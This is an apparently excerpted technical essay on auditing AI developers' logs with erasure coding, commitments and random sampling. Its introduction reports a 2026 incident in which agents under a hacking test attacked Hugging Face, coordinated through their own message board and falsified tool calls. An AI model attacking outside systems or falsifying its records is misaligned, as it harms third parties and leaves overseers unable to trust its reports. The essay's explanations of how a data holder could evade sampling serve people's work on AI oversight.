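# Random sampling of erasure-coded records as an audit check on whether an AI developer is withholding logs or evaluation data

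## Erasure coding, availability sampling and the records AI developers hold

AI developers keep logs of user conversations, AI agents' actions and training runs, along with transcripts and scores from tests. An outside auditor needs these records to check a developer's account of an incident or a test result. There are usually far more records than anyone could read, so the auditor works from a selection and may suspect that the developer is withholding others. Blockchain designers developed data availability sampling for a similar problem. By downloading a few randomly chosen pieces of a large file, someone can check that the whole file is retrievable. In an audit, this could expose a developer who is withholding records, but only if the developer had earlier published a short cryptographic value that fixes what the records contain.

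In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability spent several days attacking the AI company Hugging Face, coordinating through a message board they had made themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers from METR, an evaluation group, and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They left most of the reading to AI agents, whose work they considered often unreliable. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers reported gaps in this set, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196, some of them the same. To estimate what was still missing, the researchers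 drew 100 board messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action behind each. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the researchers noticed no sign of redaction. METR found OpenAI very forthcoming, but an auditor dealing with a less willing company would want more than an attestation.

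### The records and who writes them

Software that the developer controls writes nearly all of these records. The servers that run a model store users' prompts and the model's replies. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands or fetching web pages. The program around it, often called a harness, carries out the tool calls and writes a trace of them. Other components can log the same actions. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) compared a harness's trace with the log of a gateway through which the tool calls passed and with the state in which the agent left its environment. Training programs write their own logs of settings and results. The survey in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) found strong agreement among practitioners that audits need these logs.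 For an evaluation, a test harness writes the transcript of each attempt, and a scorer, which may itself be a model, adds the result.

Much of this material has to stay private, so developers can't remove the suspicion by publishing everything. Users expect their conversations to remain confidential, and a test question loses its value once future models can train on it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) and browser history as useful evidence missing from reports based on public data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many key details should remain confidential and that checking them takes expert judgment. An auditor is therefore likely to see only part of a private store, and how much the audit can show depends a good deal on who chooses that part.

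### Erasure codes

An auditor can check for withheld records by requesting a random sample, which is good at detecting large-scale concealment but often misses small gaps. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculated the odds of detection when a data holder must reveal each item with 10% probability. If fifty items are bad, meaning flawed, fabricated or impossible to produce, the sample includes at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If only one item is bad, the sample includes it 10% of the time, so a developer hiding a single embarrassing transcript would usually go undetected.

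An erasure code changes these odds by forcing anyone who wants to hide even a little data to withhold much more of it. It adds redundant pieces to the data so that anyone can rebuild the original from any large enough subset of the pieces. For example, if the data are the values 3 and 5, plotted at positions 0 and 1, exactly one straight line runs through both, with height 3 + 2x at position x. The same line has heights 7 and 9 at positions 2 and 3. If all four values are stored, any two of them determine the line. Someone who has only the 7 and the 9 can see that the line rises by 2 at each step and work back to 5 and then 3. Deleting only the 3 does not conceal it, because any two of the other values are enough to recover it, so the holder has to withhold three of the four.

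Reed-Solomon coding extends data of any length so that part of the result is enough to recover all of it. It relies on the fact that d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree d, just as two points determine a line. The encoder treats k pieces of data as k points, finds the one polynomial of degree k − 1 or less that passes through them, and computes its value at k further positions. Any k of the resulting 2k pieces then recover the original data. The arithmetic uses a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements, so the values cannot grow without limit. If a log fills 500,000 pieces and the code doubles them to a million, a developer who wants to conceal any part of the log must withhold at least 500,001 pieces, and about half of random requests will then hit a missing piece.

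Erasure coding requires extra storage, and the designer can choose how much. *Scaling Blockchains with Error Correction Codes* (Yang, Chin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a lighter code that turns two fragments into three, any two of which are enough to recover the original. At that ratio a long file grows by only half, but a holder can make it unrecoverable by withholding just over a third of the pieces.

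In the blockchain design that introduced availability sampling, each piece has a fixed size, 256 bytes in one illustration, and may contain only part of a transaction. Similarly, one long transcript in a coded log would be spread over thousands of pieces, and the redundant pieces would hold computed values that nobody could read as text. An auditor who receives such a piece learns that the data are there, but reading them is a separate task.

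### Commitments and Merkle roots

Random requests prove little if the developer can invent the answers. As Karamuk and colleagues point out, a holder can alter or fabricate digital data after learning which items an inspector wants, so the holder has to commit to the data before anyone knows which items will be selected. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

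A Merkle root is a single fingerprint that commits the developer to many pieces of data. For the values 3, 5, 7 and 9, the developer hashes each value, then hashes the first two fingerprints together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into the root, which it publishes as the commitment. Suppose the auditor asks for the piece at position 2, counting from zero. The developer sends the 7, the fingerprint of the 9, and the combined fingerprint of the 3 and the 5. The auditor hashes the 7, hashes the result together with the supplied fingerprints in the same order the developer used, and checks that the outcome matches the published root. An 8 in place of the 7 would give a different root, and so would the right value in the wrong position. The number of supplied fingerprints grows slowly with the number of pieces, reaching twenty for about a million pieces.

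If a private record is short or easy to guess, an outsider could hash likely guesses and compare them with any fingerprint the developer discloses. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by mixing a secret random value into each item's fingerprint. Everyone must also hold the same root. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the "split view", in which a log's operator shows different histories to different readers. Each history passes its own checks, and in an ordinary transparency log only a comparison between readers, or an independent witness, exposes the difference.

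A Merkle root also doesn't show that the developer computed the code correctly. If the four stored values were 3, 5, 7 and 10, they would have a valid root, but decoding from the 7 and the 10 would give 1 and 4 instead of 3 and 5, so the redundancy would be worthless. In a long file coded as a single row, proving such an error takes about as many pieces as the original data. *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) therefore arranges the pieces in a square and codes every row and column, so that the pieces of one faulty row are enough to prove the error. The square also makes concealment somewhat easier, because a holder can make data unrecoverable by withholding slightly more than a quarter of the pieces.

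### The light client's problem

Al-Bassam and colleagues wanted to protect the weakest participants in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together by adding batches of transactions called blocks. Full nodes download each block and check every transaction in it. Light clients, which might run on a phone, download only the block's header, a short summary that includes a Merkle root of the transactions. A full node that finds an invalid transaction can send light clients a compact proof of the fraud, but it needs the block's data to build that proof. A dishonest producer can therefore publish the header and withhold the data, and withholding a few bytes is enough to hide one fraudulent transaction. The *Primer on data availability checks* explains that a full node can't prove data are missing. If the data appear a moment after it raises an alarm, nobody can tell whether the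 producer was late or the alarm was false. Al-Bassam and colleagues had the producer erasure-code the block and put the Merkle root of the coded data in the header. Each light client requests random pieces and accepts the block only if all of them arrive. The clients also pass their pieces to full nodes, which can rebuild the block if enough clients have requested enough different pieces.

An auditor of an AI developer is in a comparable position, holding a short commitment to a large store of records but not the records themselves. No published proposal appears to apply availability sampling to AI developers' logs, so the case for using it there is inferred from how its parts work. The coding and the commitment carry over easily, because neither depends on what the data mean. The setting is less similar, because a blockchain has many independent samplers and many machines that can store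 what the samplers collect, whereas an audit may have one auditor and one company.

The closest proposals each use some parts of this approach. In a protocol by Karamuk and colleagues, whose main example is private AI benchmarks, the data holder registers a commitment with several independent servers, and public randomness then determines which items the holder must reveal. Because the protocol samples the items themselves rather than coded pieces, it often misses a single bad item. In *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a model's operator encrypts each request and response and posts them to a storage layer built to keep data available. Auditors re-run the model on a stored request and check that the output matches byte for byte. This tests whether a stored answer is genuine, but it assumes that the operator posted the exchange.

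### Four ways a record can fail an auditor

Records may be unavailable to an auditor because they were never written, they disappeared before the commitment, or the developer withheld or destroyed them afterwards. Available records may also be false.

Events often go unrecorded even when no one intends to hide them. Theodoro notes that ordinary telemetry loses entries on its own, and that a hash chain shows no gap where an entry was never written. The METR investigators encountered a similar problem. Some agents had exchanged files through outside services, and the copy of the main message board could not contain those exchanges.

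Other records are created but lost before anyone commits to them. On July 6, 2026, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the package repository that the agents had been using to communicate, and the move erased an earlier message board. Logs that use hashing to expose tampering can lose their most recent entries in a similar way. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for such a log of agent actions, needs copies on other machines to detect that an intruder has deleted the last entries.

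In both situations, the committed data leave out something that happened. Sampling draws only from the committed data, so every request can succeed without revealing the omission. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their protocol, which can show the quality of the committed items but not that the holder included everything.

A record is withheld if the commitment covers it and the developer does not produce it on request. An outsider cannot tell whether the developer is refusing to produce the record or has deleted it. In the tamper-evident system that Shiina and colleagues built, a user cannot retrieve a log from which an entry has vanished, but the system does not guarantee that the log remains available, and the user may be unable to tell a deliberate deletion from a crash. Availability sampling addresses withholding because, with erasure coding, anyone who wants to conceal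 one record must conceal a large share of the pieces. It works only if the developer commits to the records before they are lost. Had OpenAI committed to an erasure-coded copy of the first message board on July 5, the loss of that copy the next day would have left nobody able to supply the committed pieces, and a handful of random requests would have exposed the gap. A commitment made on July 7 would have covered only what remained, and every request would have succeeded.

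A record can be present and intact but still false. METR estimated that agents had deliberately falsified tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts it examined, though the falsified calls were all small tests and easy to spot. A commitment to those transcripts would have preserved the false calls exactly, and each piece would have matched the commitment's root.

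## How many random pieces reveal missing data

The number of pieces an auditor must request depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the length of the log. If a fraction f of the pieces is missing, a request for a random piece succeeds with probability 1 − f, and s independent requests all succeed with probability (1 − f)^s. If half the pieces are missing, two requests both succeed a quarter of the time, and ten all succeed about one time in a thousand.

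An auditor has no reason to request the same piece twice, and avoiding repeats makes detection slightly more likely. Say that m of n pieces are missing. The first request succeeds with probability 1 − m/n. The second draws from the n − 1 pieces that remain, and all m missing ones are still among them, so it succeeds with probability 1 − m/(n − 1). Continuing in this way gives the exact probability that all s requests succeed:

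(1 − m/n) × (1 − m/(n − 1)) × … × (1 − m/(n − s + 1))

Every factor after the first is smaller than 1 − m/n, so the simpler formula slightly overstates the developer's chance of escaping detection. When an auditor requests 30 pieces from a log of a million, half of them missing, the two results differ by about 0.04%.

Both formulas assume that the missing pieces were already missing when the auditor chose which pieces to request, and that the developer could not predict the choice. *From Indexing to Coding* (Grundei, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2025) explicitly makes the first assumption, that a dishonest holder decides which pieces to reveal before the sampling begins. This assumption fails under selective disclosure, where the developer still has every piece and decides whether to release each one when it is requested.

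### What coding changes

Suppose a developer splits a log of a million records into pieces of one record each, without erasure coding, and hides one record. An auditor who requests 30 random pieces will miss the gap 99.997% of the time. To have a 99% chance of detecting it, the auditor would have to request 990,000 pieces, nearly the whole log.

If the developer uses a Reed-Solomon code to double a log from one million pieces to two million, hiding even one record means withholding at least 1,000,001 pieces. The chance that 30 random requests all succeed is then just under (1/2)^30, or about one in a billion. A log a thousand times longer would need the same 30 requests, provided a single code could cover all of it.

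An auditor needs ln p / ln(1 − f) requests, rounded up, to reduce the chance of a miss to p. The table gives this number for several codes when p is one in a billion.

| Coding | Stored data, relative to the original | Smallest share the developer must withhold | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | one piece | all of them |
| Reed-Solomon, single row | 1.5× | just over 1/3 | 52 |
| Reed-Solomon, single row | 2× | just over 1/2 | 30 |
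| Reed-Solomon, single row | 4× | just over 3/4 | 15 |
| Reed-Solomon, rows and columns | 4× | just over 1/4 | 73 |
| Low-density parity-check code | 4× | about 1/8 | 156 |

In a low-density parity-check code, each redundant piece depends on only a few others. This makes decoding fast, but the usual decoder cannot finish if certain small sets of pieces are missing, so a developer can conceal data by withholding much less. Grundei and colleagues give the figures 73 and 156, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

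Requiring every requested piece to arrive would cause some honest developers to fail the audit, because storage systems have ordinary faults. If 1% of pieces were unreadable for innocent reasons, 30 requests would hit at least one of them 26% of the time. Erasure coding lets the auditor tolerate a few failures. If the auditor makes 40 requests and allows up to two failures, a developer withholding half the pieces would pass less than once in a billion tries, while an honest developer with 1% of its pieces unreadable would fail less than 1% of the time.

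### Coding in two dimensions

Al-Bassam and colleagues' square layout needs more storage and more requests than encoding the data as a single row twice its original size, but it allows shorter proofs of bad encoding.

The block producer cuts the data into pieces of equal size and arranges them in a square of k rows and k columns, padding the end if necessary. It extends every row from k pieces to 2k with a Reed-Solomon code and does the same for every column. It then extends the new lower rows to the right, which completes a square of 2k by 2k. With k = 2, take 3 and 5 as the first row of data and 4 and 8 as the second. In ordinary arithmetic, they grow into this square:

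| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Row 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Row 3 | 6 | 14 | 22 | 30 |

Each row and each column now follows a straight line, and the bottom right quarter comes out the same whether the producer works along the rows or down the columns. The producer computes a Merkle root for each of the 2k rows and 2k columns, then hashes these 4k roots into the single root that it publishes. A light client downloads the 4k roots and checks that they hash to the published root. It then requests the pieces at s distinct random positions and checks each one against the root of its row or column.

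Withholding the 3, the 5 and the 7 was enough to conceal the 3 in a single row, but it isn't enough in the square. Anyone can still recover the 5 from the other values in column 1, then use it with the 9 to work out the 3. So the producer has to withhold three pieces in each of the three columns containing those values, nine in all.

The general proof works the same way. A piece is unrecoverable only if its row contains at least k + 1 unrecoverable pieces, because any k pieces would restore the row. Those k + 1 pieces lie in different columns, and each of those columns must also contain at least k + 1 unrecoverable pieces. The total is therefore at least (k + 1)². A producer can prevent recovery by withholding exactly that many pieces, at the intersections of k + 1 rows and k + 1 columns. Each affected row and column then has only k − 1 pieces left, one too few to restore it. In *Foundations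 of Data Availability Sampling*, Hall-Andersen, Simkin and Wagner show the equivalent result that any 3k² − 2k of the 4k² pieces are enough to recover the data.

Nine pieces out of sixteen is 56%, but the share falls toward a quarter as the square grows. It is 26.6% for k = 32 and 25.2% for k = 256. *TCDA* (2026), a design for the network that stores the pieces, uses this margin as its reliability standard and allows up to a quarter of random requests to fail, whether because data are lost or because the machines holding them do not respond.

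Putting m = (k + 1)² and n = 4k² into the exact formula gives the chance that s distinct requests hit at least one missing piece:

1 − (1 − (k + 1)²/4k²) × (1 − (k + 1)²/(4k² − 1)) × … × (1 − (k + 1)²/(4k² − s + 1))

For large k this approaches 1 − (3/4)^s. Al-Bassam and colleagues write that 15 requests detect the gap with more than 99% probability, both for k = 32 and for k = 256. This holds for k = 32, where their formula gives 99.0%, but for k = 256 it gives 98.7%, and reaching 99.0% takes 16 requests. The error is harmless, but these samples still leave about a 1% chance of missing the gap. Reducing that chance to one in a billion takes 73 requests.

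### Checking that the code is right

These probabilities hold only if the redundant pieces are computed as the code prescribes. Suppose a developer fills the redundant half of its two million pieces with random numbers and publishes a Merkle root of the result. It can then withhold the one piece that holds an embarrassing record and answer every other request with a piece that matches the root. Thirty random requests would include the missing piece with probability 0.0015%, half the chance without coding, because on average half the requests go to the random-number pieces.

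Hall-Andersen and colleagues describe a subtler trick in which the first half of the pieces comes from a correct encoding of one file and the second half from a correct encoding of another. Two people who rebuild the file from different pieces may then obtain different logs, both of which match the published root.

Al-Bassam and colleagues use fraud proofs to catch bad encoding. A full node that has k pieces of a row can restore the rest and compute the row's Merkle root. If the result differs from the published root, the node sends out those k pieces with their Merkle proofs, and any light client can repeat the calculation. In their prototype, a proof was about 27 kilobytes for a block of about one megabyte, and a laptop verified it in a fifth of a millisecond. A light client must wait a while for a possible fraud proof before it accepts a block, and it needs a connection to at least one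 honest full node. In an audit of an AI developer, the only party with all the pieces may be the developer, which has no reason to report its own faulty encoding. Fraud proofs would work only if someone else held enough of the data, or if the auditor downloaded whole rows to test.

With polynomial commitments, nobody has to raise an alarm about a faulty encoding. The developer publishes a short value that binds it to a single polynomial of limited degree, instead of hashing the pieces. Each piece comes with a proof that it is the value of that polynomial at the requested position, so a piece from a faulty encoding has no valid proof. The usual version is KZG, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. It relies on a trusted setup, in which the participants generate public parameters from a secret number that nobody may keep, since anyone who knew it could forge proofs. Ethereum's developers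 ran a large public ceremony to generate such parameters. An audit scheme could reuse existing parameters if they support polynomials long enough for its blocks.

*FRIDA* (Hall-Andersen, Simkin and Wagner, 2024) avoids the trusted setup by using only hash functions. The developer encodes the data into a full list of coded pieces, called a codeword, and publishes its Merkle root. It then shortens the list in rounds, each time combining every small group of values into one, with weights that depend on a hash of its earlier commitments, and publishing a Merkle root of the shorter list. The final list is short enough to send whole. If the original values fit a polynomial of low enough degree, so does every shorter list. If they are far from any such polynomial, the shorter lists will almost certainly be far from one too, and spot checks that follow random positions through the rounds expose the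 mismatch.

These checks prove only that the codeword is close to a valid one. A few values could still be wrong, and a developer could hand over exactly those. The main result in *FRIDA* is that a client can catch these wrong values by also following each piece it requests through all the rounds. Any piece that passes then agrees with the nearest valid codeword, except with negligible probability.

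The next table compares the schemes on 32 megabytes of data. The first three columns of figures come from Hall-Andersen and colleagues. The last column is the size of the commitment plus the total size of the answers needed to reduce the chance of failing to detect missing data to one in a billion. The scheme with polynomial commitments, which codes rows and columns, needs 73 answers, while the two hash-based schemes, which expand each row fourfold, need 15 each.

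| Scheme | Commitment | Coded data with proofs | One answer | Auditor's total download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial commitments (trusted setup) | 39 KB | 256 MB | 0.1 KB | about 46 KB |
| Earlier hash-based scheme | 1,448 KB | 128 MB | 11.3 KB | about 1,600 KB |
| FRIDA | 465 KB | 1,032 MB | 3.9 KB | about 520 KB |

Half a megabyte matters to a phone that checks a new block every few seconds, but is negligible for an auditor. Storage is a bigger concern for an AI developer, because FRIDA requires a gigabyte for 32 megabytes of data. Most of that is proofs, which a blockchain has to store with the pieces because the pieces are spread across many separate machines. A single company could instead store just the coded data, which is four times the original size, and compute a proof when an auditor requests a piece.

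A lone auditor could also use the same requests to test both the encoding and the availability of the data. Evans, Mohnblatt and Angeris (2024) point out in *Sampling for Proximity and Availability* that every FRIDA client downloads the same spot checks, 128 of them for a common security level, and then makes its own requests. If each client chooses its own 128 positions instead, those requests test both encoding and availability. The standard security analysis holds only if the client never picks the same position twice.

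*Fast-Encodable Locally Testable Codes for Collective Data Availability Sampling* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that needs only one ordinary Merkle root and no trusted setup. Its code places the pieces on short overlapping lines, and each client downloads one line and tests whether its values satisfy a few fixed equations. A line can pass even when others are faulty, so the recovery procedure is designed to tolerate a limited number of wrong pieces as well as missing ones. The paper proves that recovery works once the code is long enough and enough clients pool their lines to cover most of the file. The scheme therefore suits a blockchain with thousands of clients better than an audit in which one organisation makes 30 requests.

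### Logs too large for one codeword

Real logs may not fit into one codeword. A Reed-Solomon code needs a different element of its finite field for each position, so the size of the field limits the length of the codeword. Zhang and colleagues note that FRIDA has this limit and that longer blocks require a larger field. Logs also grow constantly, so a developer that commits to them promptly, before anything can go missing, will produce a new codeword every hour or day.

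Suppose a log consists of 1,000 blocks of equal size, each doubled in size by its own Reed-Solomon code. To conceal a record, the developer needs to withhold only one more than half of the pieces of the encoded block that contains it, or about 0.05% of all the pieces in the log. If the auditor makes 30 random requests across the whole log, they all succeed with probability 0.9995^30, so the auditor catches the developer only 1.5% of the time. The auditor would need about 9,200 requests for a 99% chance of detection, and about 41,400 to reduce the chance of a miss to one in a billion.

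The auditor can instead sample every block. With 30 requests per block, or 30,000 in all, the chance of missing a developer that withholds half of any one block is still one in a billion. Concealing records in several blocks makes detection more likely, because the developer would have to pass 30 requests for each. For a 99% chance of detection, the auditor could make seven requests per block, or 7,000 in all.

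For a one-terabyte log with one-gigabyte blocks and one-kilobyte pieces, each answer would contain a piece and a Merkle proof of about 0.7 kilobytes. The 30,000 answers would total about 50 megabytes, or 0.005% of the log. The auditor also needs a complete list of the blocks and their roots, because it would not request pieces from a block missing from the list.

The other remedy is to interleave the blocks, so that each piece contains data from all of them. The developer joins the first coded piece from each of the 1,000 blocks into one large piece, then does the same with the second pieces, and so on. It publishes one Merkle root of the large pieces. Hall-Andersen and colleagues show that interleaving leaves the recovery threshold unchanged, so if any half of the pieces restores a single block, any half of the large pieces restores all 1,000. To conceal part of any block, the developer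 must therefore withhold more than half of the large pieces, and 30 requests are again enough.

Interleaving cuts the number of requests from 30,000 to 30, but each answer is 1,000 times as long. In the terabyte example, the auditor therefore still downloads 30 megabytes of log data, the same amount as when sampling every block. The total download is smaller because the Merkle proofs shrink from about 20 megabytes to almost nothing. Checking the encoding also takes less work. *FRIDA* includes a version for interleaved blocks in which the developer adds all the blocks together with random weights and proves that the sum is properly coded. The auditor computes the same weighted sum for each large piece it receives and checks that it matches. A faulty block would almost certainly make the sum faulty, so one proof covers all 1,000 blocks.

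The main drawback of interleaving is delay, because the developer cannot compute the combined root until it has the last block, and records could disappear in the meantime. The developer could publish a root for each block straight away and the combined root later, but the auditor would then have to check the sampled pieces against both, which again requires the 30,000 Merkle proofs. For an auditor with an ordinary internet connection, sampling every block seems better, because it lets the developer commit early and adds only a few tens of megabytes to download.

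Grundei and colleagues, who work at the blockchain company Optimum, extend the idea behind interleaving by making each answer depend on the entire file. The developer commits to the uncoded data, arranged as a matrix. The auditor sends one random coefficient for each column, and the developer multiplies the columns by their coefficients and returns the sum. If a column is missing, the developer can compute the sum only if that column's coefficient is zero. The chance of this in a single request is one in 65,536 with two-byte coefficients and far below one in a billion with eight-byte coefficients. The auditor then checks the sum against the commitment in a second exchange.

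This method needs no stored redundancy, no trusted setup and no third party to look for bad encoding. For 32 megabytes of data, Grundei and colleagues put the auditor's download at about 5 kilobytes, compared with 47 kilobytes for a two-dimensional code with polynomial commitments. But the developer does more work. It has to read the whole log to answer each request, and to commit to the data it must do one elliptic-curve multiplication, which is much slower than hashing, for every element. With the eight-byte elements that Grundei and colleagues use, a one-terabyte log would require 125 billion multiplications.

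## What a passed sample tells one auditor about one developer

A developer that has destroyed half of a log's coded pieces will almost certainly fail a test of 30 random requests. But a developer that still has every piece can pass the test and then refuse every later request, leaving the auditor with 30 pieces of a log that may have millions. Light clients in a blockchain defend against this by sampling the same block in their thousands and pooling what they receive. An auditor working alone gets a weaker guarantee, which research on cloud storage describes best.

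### Why the blockchain guarantee needs many samplers

In the design by Al-Bassam and colleagues, full nodes rebuild a block once light clients have passed them enough pieces, and the producer can then no longer withhold any of it. Until then, the producer can use selective disclosure, answering requests as they arrive and stopping just before the released pieces would allow recovery. The clients that asked first receive every piece they requested, so they accept a block that nobody can rebuild.

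The number of clients the producer can fool this way depends on the size of the block. With k = 64, the original square has 4,096 pieces and the coded square has 16,384, of which any 12,160 are enough for recovery. If each client requests 10 different pieces at random, many clients' requests overlap, so it takes 2,258 clients to collect 12,160 different pieces with more than 99% probability. The next table gives the number of clients for other sizes.

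| Original square | Pieces after coding | Clients needed, 2 requests each | 10 requests each | 50 requests each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 1,024 | 692 | 138 | 28 |
| 32 × 32 | 4,096 | 2,805 | 561 | 112 |
| 64 × 64 | 16,384 | 11,289 | 2,258 | 451 |
| 128 × 128 | 65,536 | over 40,000 | about 9,000 | 1,811 |

The total number of requests is nearly constant within each row, at about 22,600 for k = 64. A lone auditor could make all of them itself, or only 12,160 if it avoided repeats. But the original log fills only 4,096 pieces, so the auditor would need to download less if it asked for the log instead.

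Al-Bassam and colleagues propose protecting the clients that ask first by making requests unlinkable, so that the producer cannot tell which requests come from the same client, and by having requests reach it in random order. A mix network, which shuffles messages from many senders, could do both. The producer must still refuse some requests to keep the block unrecoverable, but it can no longer choose to answer some clients in full and refuse others. If the clients together request every piece at least once, a producer with k = 64 must refuse at least 4,225 requests. These refusals fall on clients at random, so every client has the same chance of noticing.

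Anonymity doesn't help a lone auditor, because the developer knows who sent every request. The developer can answer all of them and still withhold enough pieces that no one can rebuild the log.

### What the formal definitions promise

Hall-Andersen and colleagues define the guarantee through three properties. Completeness means that if everyone follows the protocol, every client accepts and their pooled answers yield the original data. Soundness means that if enough clients accept, their pooled answers yield some data, except with negligible probability. Consistency means two groups of clients holding the same commitment cannot rebuild different data.

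Hall-Andersen and colleagues state that a single light client cannot be convinced that the data are fully available. Their definition of soundness accounts for selective disclosure by letting the adversary see each request before choosing its answer. The adversary could answer one client honestly and ignore all the others, and nobody could rebuild the data from that client's answers because they are shorter than the data. Soundness therefore requires enough clients to accept.

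A stricter property, subset soundness, also lets the adversary choose which clients to fool after seeing what all of them requested. Benedikt and Francesco, in *Revisiting Secure DAS in One and Two Dimensions*, use it to work out how many requests each participant in Ethereum's sampling scheme should make. In that scheme the pieces are the columns of a table, k of them coded into 2k. Suppose that n clients make s requests each, and that the adversary wants to fool a fraction ε of them. Its chance of success, p, then satisfies

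p ≤ C(n, εn) × C(2k, k − 1) × ((k − 1)/2k)^(sεn)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first factor counts the groups of clients that the adversary could try to fool. The second counts the sets of columns that it could release while staying one short of the k needed for recovery. The last is the probability that every request from one particular group falls within one particular set of released columns. Multiplying them adds up the adversary's chances over every combination of group and set, so the bound holds even if it picks the best combination after seeing all the requests.

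Benedikt and Francesco aim for p of at most 2^−30, or about one in a billion. With 10,000 clients, 64 columns coded into 128, and an adversary trying to fool 5% of the clients, each client has to request seven columns, about 11% of the original data. About 95% of this requirement comes from the first factor, which reflects the adversary's freedom to choose which 500 clients to fool.

### The calculation for one auditor

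With a single auditor, n and ε are both 1, and the first factor disappears because there is only one possible victim. If the chance that a request hits a released column is rounded up to one half, the condition becomes

s ≥ log₂ C(128, 63) + 30 ≈ 154.2

The auditor would therefore have to draw 155 columns at random, although only 128 exist.

This is possible because the formula allows repeated draws, and 155 draws would hit about 90 different columns on average. An auditor that avoids repeats needs only 64, since any 64 columns are enough to recover the data. But 64 columns hold as much data as the original log, so sampling doesn't reduce how much a lone auditor must download to be sure it can rebuild the log.

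Several auditors could share the work by pooling their answers. With ten auditors, the same formula gives 16 columns each if all ten must pass, or 33 each if any five passes are enough. Each auditor would download less than the full log, but together they would still have all of it, which a developer with confidential records may not accept.

A sample of 30 is still enough to find out whether the developer had enough pieces to rebuild the log when the requests arrived. A developer that had kept only 63 of the 128 columns would pass less than once in a billion tries. The figure of 155 applies to a more ambitious aim, where the auditor wants to rebuild the log from the answers it has received and the developer may decide what to release after seeing the requests.

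### Proofs of retrievability

Cloud storage is the simplest setting for this more modest question. A client gives a file to a storage company, deletes its own copy, and wants to check from time to time that the company still has the file. Before deleting its copy, the client could prepare a list of secret keys and store a hash of the file under each one. For each check, it would reveal a key and ask the company for the matching hash. But the company would have to read the whole file each time, and the client would need a new hash for every check.

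A proof of retrievability, which Juels and Kaliski introduced in *PORs* in 2007, requires the company storing the file to read only a small part of it. Before handing the file over, the client divides it into groups of blocks and adds redundant blocks to each group with an error-correcting code, which, unlike an erasure code, can repair wrong blocks as well as missing ones. The client then encrypts the blocks, adds many random-valued blocks called sentinels, and shuffles everything into a secret order. The company can't tell sentinels from encrypted data. To run a check, the client names the positions of some sentinels and compares the returned values with the ones it expects.

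A company that has discarded a fifth of the blocks has probably lost about a fifth of the sentinels too, so checking several hundred sentinels will almost certainly reveal the loss. If the company has lost only three blocks, the check will probably miss them, but the error-correcting code can restore them.

Juels and Kaliski work through an example with a two-gigabyte file cut into 16-byte blocks. Encoding expands each group of 223 blocks to 255, and the client adds a million sentinels, so the stored file is about 15% larger. Each sentinel works only once, because a check reveals its position. At 1,000 sentinels per check, they last nearly three years of daily checks. If the company corrupts 0.5% of the blocks, each check has at least a 71% chance of detecting the damage, and the chance that 12 checks all miss it is below one in a million. The chance that this much corruption makes the file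 unrecoverable is below one in 200,000.

The security proof relies on an extractor, a procedure that retrieves the file by sending the company the same kind of requests as the checks and decoding the answers. Juels and Kaliski show that if a company is likely to pass a check, the extractor can, with high probability, recover the file from its answers. The proof assumes that the company treats the extractor's requests and the checks alike. In practice, an extractor sends far more requests than a check does, so a company could notice and stop answering.

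Juels and Kaliski acknowledge that a company can pass every check and still refuse to release the file. They argue that any meaningful definition must restrict the company's behavior in some way, because a company can always stop cooperating once it detects an attempt to retrieve the file. Their proof therefore treats the company as a snapshot that the extractor can query repeatedly and reset after each answer, which they compare to having a memory dump or backup tape from the company's server. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an auditor with the legal power to copy the developer's disks.

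Later schemes make a similar assumption. In *Proofs of Retrievability*, Bowers, Juels and Oprea describe two phases. The client first runs q checks. A holder that gives wrong answers to more than a fraction ε of requests passes all of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^q. The client then retrieves the file, assuming that the error rate stays below ε. Bowers and colleagues call this restriction on the error rate fundamental to all proofs of retrievability.

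### Provable data possession

*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) addresses the same problem with tags instead of sentinels. The client uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each block and stores the tags with the file. For each check, it chooses random blocks and weights. The company combines the blocks and tags using those weights and sends back two short values, which the client verifies with its key. Because the weights change every time, the company can't discard the blocks and keep only precomputed sums.

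A longer version of this work, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the example of a four-gigabyte file with a million blocks, plus 128 megabytes of tags. Checking 460 random blocks requires a 168-byte challenge and a 148-byte answer. If 1% of the blocks are lost, the check detects the loss with more than 99% probability, since the chance that the sample includes none of the lost blocks is about 0.99^460, or 0.98%.

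Bowers and colleagues consider provable data possession weaker than a proof of retrievability because it has no extractor and so doesn't guarantee that the client can recover the file. In the longer version of their paper, Ateniese and colleagues add an error-correcting code to handle small losses. With reasonable settings, this improves the guarantee from about one failure in 100 to one in ten billion.

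The short answers would suit confidential logs, because the auditor could check thousands of pieces without seeing any of them. But the security of the tags depends on who holds the secret key, which would be a problem in an audit.

### When the developer does the encoding

In both storage schemes, the client encodes its own file and keeps the secrets. An AI developer would write, encode and store its own log, which would defeat several of the protections.

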